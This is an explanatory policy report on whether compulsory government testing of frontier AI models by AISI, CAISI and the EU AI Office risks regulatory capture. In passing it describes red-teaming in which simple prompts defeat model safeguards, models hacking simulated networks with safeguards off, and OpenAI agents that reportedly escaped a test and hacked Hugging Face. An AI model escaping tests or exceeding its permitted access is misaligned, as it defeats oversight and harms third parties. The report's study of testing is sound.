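# Regulatory capture risks in compulsory government testing of AI models

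## Government testing of AI models and the meaning of regulatory capture

Since 2023 several governments have set up testing bodies, organisations that evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. They test whether the most capable models can, for example, break into computer networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. The main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

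In Britain and the United States, AI developers take part in government tests voluntarily. EU law can now require them to, and some British MPs want the UK to have a similar power. Such a power means that a fairly small group of officials must judge a few very rich companies while depending on them for much of what they know. This creates a worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency meant to police an industry ends up serving it.

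### From access to a published result

AISI described its testing procedure in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers and was still called the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. Details may have changed since, but the outline is still a useful guide to what a testing body does. AISI could not test every model that companies released, so it chose models by their estimated risk, which it judged partly by the computing power used to train them and partly by how widely people would be able to use them (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

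The developer then has to give testers access to the model, before or after its public release. Sometimes it supplies a version without the safeguards, which are the filters and training that make a public model refuse harmful requests. A tester who gets only refusals learns about the safeguards but little about what the model could do without them.

Testing usually starts with automated sets of questions, which are broad but shallow. One early set had 101 questions on microbiology, and the accuracy of the models that AISI examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Experts use the scores to choose areas to examine more closely, then try to draw out harmful abilities or break the model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Other studies measure "uplift", which is how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than with existing tools such as web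 search. For AI agents, which can use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, testers set a whole task and see how far the agent gets. Testers also attack the safeguards separately. In AISI's early trials with the company Faculty AI, simple prompts defeated the safeguards at once, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours.

Reporting is the last step, and much of it is private. AISI gives the developer feedback but does not guarantee its accuracy. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only selected results, leaving out proprietary or security-sensitive material. The institute does not certify any model as safe. In 2024 it described itself as "a secondary check" and left the decision to release with the developer.

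A recent case illustrates these steps. The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken the hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The hardest range had stronger security controls than the April one, and its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find.

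The conditions also favoured the attacker in some respects. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The result is therefore good evidence of a sharp rise in ability since the spring, but weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. The test also had no legal consequence, and AISI could not have delayed either model whatever it found.

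### What each body can legally do

Public debate tends to conflate voluntary access agreements, compulsory testing and the power to block a model's release. Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer lets a testing body examine a model and may withdraw from the agreement. Under compulsory testing, the law requires the developer to allow the examination. A power to block release goes further, and a government could require testing without it. Officials would then see every model and publish their findings or brief ministers on them, but the company would still decide when to launch.

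According to the government's page on it, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It is large for a body of its kind, reporting funding of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It also lists access to leading models before deployment among its advantages. Companies give this access voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and that cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.

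Relying on developers' goodwill has failed before. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a study of the early testing bodies by a British research organisation, cites reports from 2024 that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it requested before releasing their latest models. AISI has evidently obtained better access since, at least with some firms, but developers that cooperate now have no duty to continue.

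CAISI works on similar terms. It is part of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration and took its present name in June 2025. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow government staff to evaluate models before and after public release and to do related research, but they do not give CAISI a veto.

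The United States has since added a narrower, voluntary framework. President Trump required it in an executive order of 2 June 2026, and the White House completed it by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers pre-release cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them. A White House official said that talks on the next steps had begun.

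The EU is the exception. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act allows the Office to evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't show whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Office can request access through the provider's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation risks such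 a fine, which makes the testing compulsory.

Even so, a developer may put a new model on the European market without the AI Office's prior approval, so the EU's power over release is mostly the power to intervene afterward.

| Testing body | How it obtains models | Can it compel access? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Voluntary agreements | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No | No |
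| AI Office (EU) | Cooperation or formal request | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | No approval needed in advance; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |

### Governments that are weighing compulsion

Britain has come close to legislating several times. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to Rough (2026), *AI safety*, a briefing from the House of Commons Library. The government later agreed with another parliamentary committee that a law specific to AI was necessary. It also undertook to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a British society for technology law. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the plan would not necessarily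 have made testing compulsory. No such law has followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but as of October they had not used the power.

In April Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and described AISI's role as building evidence about risks (Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*). His tone had shifted somewhat by October, when he promised in a speech at Imperial College London to "legislate wherever necessary", though he did not commit the government to a law on testing (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

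On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, as Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. Reynolds's chief objection was that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds added that no country could pass such a law alone, and that the AI race was largely between the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as warning that the matter is "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials reportedly have a more specific fear, which is that AISI would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

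The objection has some merit. The committee of MPs itself acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of UK law. But the objection rests on a forecast of how companies would behave, which its opponents do not share. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Shortly before, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for pre-release testing to become the norm. The EU's experience will be relevant, although its powers are only four months old and developers would lose more by leaving its market, which is much larger than Britain's.

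When CAISI signed its new agreements, Axios noted reports that the US administration was considering pre-clearance, which would require companies to get the government's agreement before releasing new models. The June order provided only for voluntary tests.

### What counts as regulatory capture

The term "regulatory capture" is common in arguments about AI and often used loosely. According to SCL, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few technology firms raced to dominate the market. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that commentators tend to mention capture in passing and seldom explain how it would happen. They also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from companies that stand to gain by making them.

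Under their own definition, regulatory capture occurs when industry's influence on policymakers results in a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. "Policy" here includes how officials enforce a rule as well as what the rule says. A testing body could therefore be captured even under an excellent statute, for instance if it quietly excused one company from a test that it applied to the rest.

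The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, and its goals can conflict, as when stricter safety rules slow down useful products. Wei and colleagues do not settle which outcomes in AI policy count as captured, though they mention catastrophic accidents and monopolies among the outcomes that earlier writers have treated as harmful. The second condition is causal, so showing that a company lobbied and that a bad rule followed is not enough to meet it.

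Capture can make rules too strict or too lenient. In entry-barrier capture, the rules are stricter than the public needs and keep competitors out. This is the older idea, dating back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, and it is what most people in AI policy mean by capture. The usual AI example is a licence. Suppose the leading developers lobbied for a law requiring every general-purpose model to pass a long and expensive government test before release, and much of the test did nothing for safety. A company with billions in revenue could absorb the cost, but a start-up might never reach the market. This example is hypothetical for the three testing bodies, since none of them issues licences.

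Weakening capture leaves the rules, or their enforcement, laxer than the public needs. The EU's AI Act is a possible case. Wei and colleagues note that companies fought against the regulation of general-purpose models while the EU was drafting the law. This shows that companies tried to influence the law, but to call the outcome capture, one would also have to show that the final text protects the public less well than it should and that the lobbying was the reason. The final Act does include rules for these models, including the power to fine their makers. We can't tell from the lobbying alone whether it softened those rules or largely failed.

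Several other things resemble capture without amounting to it, and industry influence is the most common. Regulators need to hear from the companies they oversee, and Wei and colleagues consider some participation inevitable and desirable, especially in a field as technical as AI. AISI could hardly have measured what OpenAI's models can do with their safeguards off if it had refused to deal with OpenAI. If industry persuades a government to adopt a rule that serves the public, it has influenced the government without capturing it.

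A testing error is not regulatory capture unless a company helped cause it. AISI's setup mistake in December gave the models a head start, which risked making them look somewhat more capable than they were. A mistake like this can mislead ministers, and a worse one could do real damage. A policy that happens to benefit industry is also not capture if industry did nothing to bring it about.

Underfunding is less clear-cut, because Wei and colleagues list an agency that lacks the money to enforce its rules among the possible results of capture. On their account, a shortage of money can satisfy the first condition, but the second still needs evidence. In 2024 AISI lacked the capacity to test every model, but it was only a few months old, and a small staff at a new organisation is not evidence of lobbying. The shortage would suggest capture if developers had campaigned to keep AISI's budget small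 and ministers had given way to them.

Political interference should also be distinguished from capture. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director of CAISI after four days. This may be an example of politicians overriding a testing body, which threatens its independence whoever is behind it. It would be evidence of capture only if a developer had sought the removal and the public was worse off as a result. Politicians have their own reasons for removing officials, and a government can control a testing body without companies being involved.

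Reynolds's argument is perhaps the hardest to classify. Wei and colleagues list private threats as a means of influence, in which a company warns, openly or by implication, of bad consequences if a policy goes ahead. A developer that hinted it would withhold its models from any country with a testing law would be making such a threat. A minister who only guesses that developers would do so has not been threatened, although the guess may have the same effect on the law. And if the minister is right that compulsion would leave Britain knowing less about the newest models, declining to legislate might not harm the public.

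Disagreements about compulsory testing mostly concern where capture would come from. Some critics expect a legally required test to become a barrier that only the leading firms can clear. Supporters of compulsory testing see a greater risk of capture in the present arrangements, because testers who can lose access at any time have a motive to avoid offending developers. Others think the choice matters less than either side supposes, because any regulator would rely on industry for many of its ideas and measurements.

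Much then depends on narrower questions. One is what evidence would distinguish a captured testing body from one that made an honest but lenient judgement. Another is whether people who move between developers and testing bodies (the "revolving door") carry a bias with them. A third is whether officials can test a model fairly when its maker controls their access and supplies some of their tools. Somebody also has to set the danger threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a model needs extra safeguards or is unfit for release. At present developers do much of this themselves. For example, AISI judged that its December results supported a "Critical" rating, but the rating was OpenAI's own. People also disagree about whether one body can both promote the AI industry and police it, and about whether the leading firms would gain or lose money from compulsory tests. The largest question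 is whether capture is more likely when the law compels developers to open their models to testing, or when they do so voluntarily and can stop.

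## The case that compulsory testing would serve the leading firms

The fear that a testing law would end up protecting the largest AI developers draws on the work of the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was arguing against the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public.

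Stigler's explanation depends on how gains and losses are spread. The United States then had oil import quotas, which he estimated cost the country at least $5 billion a year. He held that such favours cost the public more than the industry gains, and that informed voters would have rejected the quotas. But the loss was roughly $25 per American, too little to make anyone study oil policy, while each refiner had enough at stake to pay for a campaign. A politician who refuses such an industry faces its determined opposition and gets little thanks from other voters.

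Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer regulation to cash subsidies. Subsidies attract new firms, which then share the money, whereas limits on entry keep new firms out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they carried grew enormously.

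The theory has well-known weaknesses. Stigler found, as his theory predicted, that truck weight limits were stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways, but he admitted that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust". An anniversary essay published by ProMarket begins its list of faults in Stigler's article with his most famous sentence, which it says overclaims. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version of the theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still harm competition. Large drug companies cope with the cost of proving a medicine safe far better than small ones do, and many smaller American banks closed under the safety rules of 2010. This version is more useful for AI because it does not require the tests to be pointless or the officials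 corrupt.

### How the argument applies to AI

Frontier AI has the kind of concentration that Stigler thought made lobbying effective. Only five developers have agreements with CAISI. When so few firms would benefit from a rule, each can expect a large share of the gain, and none can easily leave the lobbying to the others. A bad testing law would harm everyone who might have used a cheaper or better model from a company that never got started, and most of them would never know they had been harmed.

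A testing body also needs staff who understand the models, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers. Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that officials may lack technical expertise, partly because governments pay less than technology companies. Dickinson adds that even expert officials may not know how a company adjusts its product in use or weighs one risk against another, because that knowledge stays inside the firm. Geoffrey Douglas writes in The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) that aviation and drug regulators can draw on decades of records of crashes and side effects, while an AI regulator would have to set standards with almost no such record.

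Officials therefore ask the firms, and the firms describe what they already do. Dickinson expects them to present their own methods as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different designs or less money will struggle to follow. A company that has spent years on one way of measuring biological risk may also sincerely think it the best. Either way, if its method becomes the legal standard, the company has already paid most of the cost of complying, while a rival with a different approach has to start again.

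Large companies can bear the cost of the tests more easily than small ones, and that cost may also reach more firms over time. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a threshold that covers only the leading firms today will later cover smaller ones, some of them unable to comply.

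Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Ball notes that a person who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can often remove the safeguards cheaply. A test of whether safeguards hold up could therefore fail every powerful open-weight model, however careful its developer, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers could pass. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI against Meta, but this advantage alone would not amount to capture. If a downloaded model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the weakness is a real danger, and a rule against it is not too strict merely because competitors welcome it.

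Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it quickly to head off a ballot measure, and used some wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. According to Dickinson, the companies tried to shape the bill rather than block it. They softened some provisions, and the remaining compliance costs burdened small firms more, so the same statute showed signs of both weakening and entry-barrier capture. Dickinson grants that it also gave users meaningful new rights. The episode is good evidence that large technology firms can influence a complicated law written quickly, but it doesn't show that Californians would have been better off without the law.

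### What the critics predict

Several critics expect open models to suffer most. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 item in the computer scientist Andrew Ng's newsletter, supports a standard set of tests but argues that the market should produce it. The item predicts that compulsory government tests before release would slow American developers relative to foreign ones and might thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture. Ng has a stake in this, since his businesses teach people to build with AI and invest in start-ups, and both benefit from cheap models that anyone can use.

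David Sacks has made the accusation most prominently. In October 2025, while White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was then objecting to state regulation, which he said was damaging start-ups, not to government testing.

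Sacks extended this argument in September 2026, six months after leaving his post as Trump's AI czar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that leading developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down but should stop seeking an exemption from competition law and an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks, a venture capitalist who has made much of his money from technology companies, still chaired the president's council of science advisers at the time.

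In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson offers the most detailed forecast. He compares a future AI regulator to the Civil Aeronautics Board. He predicts that if Congress ties approval to model size, Anthropic will pass and start-ups will not. He expects the agency's advisers to come from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's investors, and the evaluator to be METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He thinks Meta would lose most. As far as the column shows, Erickson's stake is political rather than commercial. He discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column at his request.

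His comparison with the airlines is weaker than it looks. The Board decided whether the public needed another airline, so it could turn away a safe one. A testing body assesses whether a model is dangerous, so a newcomer with a safe model should pass. The comparison would fit much better if the law gave officials wide discretion over who could release a model.

Other critics worry more about capture by groups outside the AI industry. Ball accepts that regulators tend to defer to better-informed firms, but observes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He also sees a danger that lawyers, health care providers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens could press a central regulator to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. He objects to a single government regulator,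 but lists testing among the safeguards that a good system might include. He would prefer competing private overseers. Fathom, one of his employers when he wrote the paper, promotes that approach.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that vetting before release "invites political capture". He reasons that a government that can hold back a company's product can demand changes to what the model tells people about politics. He points to China, where a system of registration and security reviews gradually turned into licensing, with approval depending partly on ideology. Loesel would keep CAISI's voluntary tests. The risk he describes is serious, but it is political interference rather than regulatory capture, and his forecast is almost the reverse of Sacks's because the government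 would have power over the leading developers.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics often conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the leading firms want compulsory testing, that it would favour them, and that the testers would obey them.

Anthropic wants compulsory testing. In June 2026 it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would also place evaluators inside companies and limit the pace of development. OpenAI has proposed a milder scheme in which the evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The small, well-organised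 lobby that Stigler describes is powerful only if its members want the same thing, but these two companies disagree on the central question of a veto. Companies' public proposals also have to be compared with what they lobby for in private.

Supporting a rule is poor evidence of a selfish motive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the older "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their illegal sales. In R Street's account, the people who campaign for AI safety are the Baptists. They can be sincere even if companies profit from the result, and one company may include both sincere campaigners and people who want the profit.

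Whether testing would favour the leading firms depends on the details of the law. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by developers that earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those limits would exempt most of the start-ups that Erickson expects the proposal to shut out. They would include Meta, but by Erickson's figures Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford the tests. The stronger concern is that its open-weight models might fail them. A young company would become subject to the rules just as it grew big enough to challenge the leaders. The effect on profits would depend on how much the tests cost and how long they took.

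Politics can also help smaller firms, as Stigler recognised. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. He thought this was typical of industries with many firms, and frontier AI has few. Still, exempting small developers from testing is a similar concession.

The claim that testers would obey the firms has the least direct support. Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Erickson lists donations that connect Anthropic's investors to safety groups. Such ties could give the firms influence, but to show that they had used it, critics would need evidence of a softened test or a buried result, and neither Sacks nor Erickson offers any. METR is also a private body, so its ties are little evidence of how AISI or CAISI behaves.

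A completely independent testing body could still help the largest companies if its tests were expensive enough, so the rest of the argument does not require testers to obey those companies. If testers were lenient to every developer, the leading firms would find the tests easier to pass but would gain no protection from competitors.

### Who gains from the accusation

Those who reject this argument reply that accusations of capture can also serve business interests. A developer that wants no rules could avoid them by persuading the public that any rule would favour its rivals. A writer for Gizmodo mocked Sacks, an investor inside the administration, for worrying about Anthropic's regulatory capture but not his own. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly about industry influence leading to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals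 over others.

The accusation is also easy to make. Any competent testing law will draw on developers' knowledge, and if a large developer supports it, critics can cite that support as proof of capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted on the day of Anthropic's proposal that it would bring new accusations of this kind. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, who has a stake of his own as an Anthropic co-founder, had called Sacks's attack the previous autumn "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

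A self-interested accuser may still be right, and some people who fear capture want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules for AI but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Their position cannot serve an industry that wants to avoid regulation. They accept much of Sacks's diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion, that somebody other than the leading developers should design the rules.

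## The case that compulsion would free testers from the firms

In 2024 the House of Lords committee that warned of capture also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, SCL reported. People who share its concerns about capture and safety argue that testers with a legal right of access would not need to keep developers happy.

AISI is the usual example of a tester that depends on the firms. If one of the few frontier developers withdrew, AISI would lose a large part of what it exists to study, while the company would lose an outside check that it could partly buy elsewhere. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI highly effective but warns that it can no longer take early access for granted. Its reason is that the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models, and access returned only after 17 days.

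### How dependence could soften a test

The testers know what they could lose, so they could adjust their work even if the developer never threatened them.

Testers who need a company's consent might start by narrowing the scope of the test. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers could usually only send prompts to a model through an ordinary software interface, and could not examine its training data. Without the data, they found it hard to know whether a model had dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to look for. A body that needs the company's consent may ask for the data once and give up if the company refuses. It may also adopt the company's priorities. Many evaluators told the institute that existing tests suited companies better than the public or regulators, partly because large technology companies have commercial reasons to measure performance and risks to their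 reputation first.

The developer also decides when to hand over a model and when to launch it, which gives it another advantage. Testers who want three more weeks have to ask for a favour that could lose the company sales, so they may settle for a shallower test. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. This could happen without any dishonesty, because small changes can override a model's safety features.

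The wording of a report is even easier to soften. When testers show a company their draft to catch mistakes, the company can ask them to call a weakness "limited" instead of "serious". If the evidence could support either word, testers who need access to the company's next model have a reason to agree.

Finally, a testing body can decide not to publish. AISI releases only selected results, so it could withhold an awkward one without breaking any rule. Developers may also control what other evaluators publish. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not name the evaluator or describe the missing material. A company can have good security reasons for redacting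 a report.

Any one of these concessions could be reasonable, but repeated over many tests, they could produce weakening capture even if no official was corrupt and no company made an improper demand.

AISI's record somewhat weakens this argument. According to a 2026 article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The article's author held a Google policy fellowship, but a timid testing body would be unlikely to produce such findings. AISI published its results on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

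Still, neither case tested AISI's independence much. Anthropic had already declared Mythos too dangerous to release, so AISI's warning matched what the company had said. OpenAI could fix GPT-5 before launch and take some credit for it. A harder test would be for AISI to report, against a developer's wishes, that a model already on sale was unsafe.

### Third Way's proposal

The fullest American proposal comes from Third Way, a centre-left think tank. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the present system lets developers "walk away at any time", and that the public would not accept this for cars, medicines or nuclear power.

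Sexton would require an independent evaluation of every frontier model before its release in the United States. The law would define "frontier" by the amount of training and by capability, though Sexton does not suggest figures. Evaluators would judge only whether a model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Oversight would continue after release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. Decisions to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible, and evaluators would publish as much of their reasoning as they could. They would also consult the intelligence agencies, whose classified information may bear on a model's safety.

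Much of the memo concerns equal treatment. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to it worldwide. Sexton writes that no systematic evaluation had found Fable more dangerous than other models. Another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Sexton cites, the order came from talks between those officials and Amazon's chief executive. The government issued no such order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

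Sexton asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after the company fell out with the Department of War, but does not claim to know. The memo also does not accuse Amazon of seeking the suspension, so the episode is closer to political interference than to proven capture. Still, if a model's fate depends on how its maker gets on with officials, every developer has a reason to cultivate them, and a company could hurt a rival by calling the right official. Such relationships should matter less when every developer faces the same published test.

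Sexton would accept as the evaluator either CAISI with a much larger budget or an Independent Verification Organization, a new kind of private auditor that the government would license to check developers' safety claims. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included these auditors in a draft of the Great American AI Act, which they published in June, and in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even while it was in development.

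Sexton thinks private auditors might work faster than a government agency and be better protected from the White House. But developers would pay the auditors, and Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn them into "rubber stamps for industry". Auditors who need a developer's fees have much the same reason to please it as testers who need access to its models. Both proposals fall short of what Sexton wants because neither requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

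### British proposals

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for powers to obtain models, their training data and accompanying documents, and to block unsafe releases. It considered a testing regime "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It compared AI testing with drug regulation, where companies help choose how a clinical trial will measure success but regulators decide whether the drug goes on sale. It likened voluntary AI testing to checking a new drug against standards set by its manufacturer alone.

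The institute also acknowledged that this comparison has limits, because regulators know fairly well how patients will use a cancer drug, whereas one AI model can go into thousands of different products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on published research and on interviews with developers, evaluators, academics and civil society groups. It concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether products built on these models are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. A legal power would not fix that, because testers could become more independent and still have poor tests.

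By July 2026 the institute was praising AISI's "world-class technical capacity" but still objecting to its dependence on voluntary cooperation. It also said AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action, so officials could identify a danger without anyone preventing it. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model caused harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

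Several MPs have reached similar conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

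The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for such powers. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The simpler explanation is that ministers and Parliament, not AISI, decide what the law requires, though a supporter of compulsion might see this as the caution of a body that cannot risk annoying anyone.

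### What the argument assumes

The case for compulsion depends on a law being able to produce useful cooperation as well as access. For its December test, AISI needed OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. Testers may also need engineers to explain odd results or help set up the model. A resentful company could obey a court order while supplying the model through a slow connection and sending every question to its lawyers. Detailed legislation would help, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's list of training data and documents is a start. But a law can't easily require engineers to mention problems that the testers haven't thought to ask about.

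Another concern for Britain is Reynolds's fear of losing access to foreign models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no compulsory testing law, so such a law did not cause the British delays, and the figures do not show how many more it would cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks that a market of nearly 70 million people gives Britain enough leverage to make access a condition of doing business there, though it would prefer Britain to act with the United States and the EU. The United States would have far more leverage with a law of its own, because many of the leading developers are based there.

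The argument also assumes that the testing body will have enough skilled staff to use its powers. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, contrasted AISI's funding, which she put at £80 million a year, with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. Most of that spending has nothing to do with safety, so the ratio exaggerates the problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has recruited top technical people despite its lower salaries, and call its technical staff its most critical asset. An understaffed regulator might have to let developers run the tests and only check their paperwork, which would bring back much of the dependence the law was meant to end.

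The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. It thought regulating AI might cost more, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry might be necessary. Companies would then be paying for their own regulator, but a compulsory levy is safer than a voluntary agreement in one respect, because a company that disliked a result could not stop paying.

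### A power worth capturing

The most serious objection is that compulsion might end the testers' fear of losing access but give developers a stronger motive to control them. A bad report from AISI may embarrass a developer today, but the same report could cost it months of revenue if the government could block the model. Developers would then have much more reason to influence who ran the testing body, what counted as a failure and which companies were exempt.

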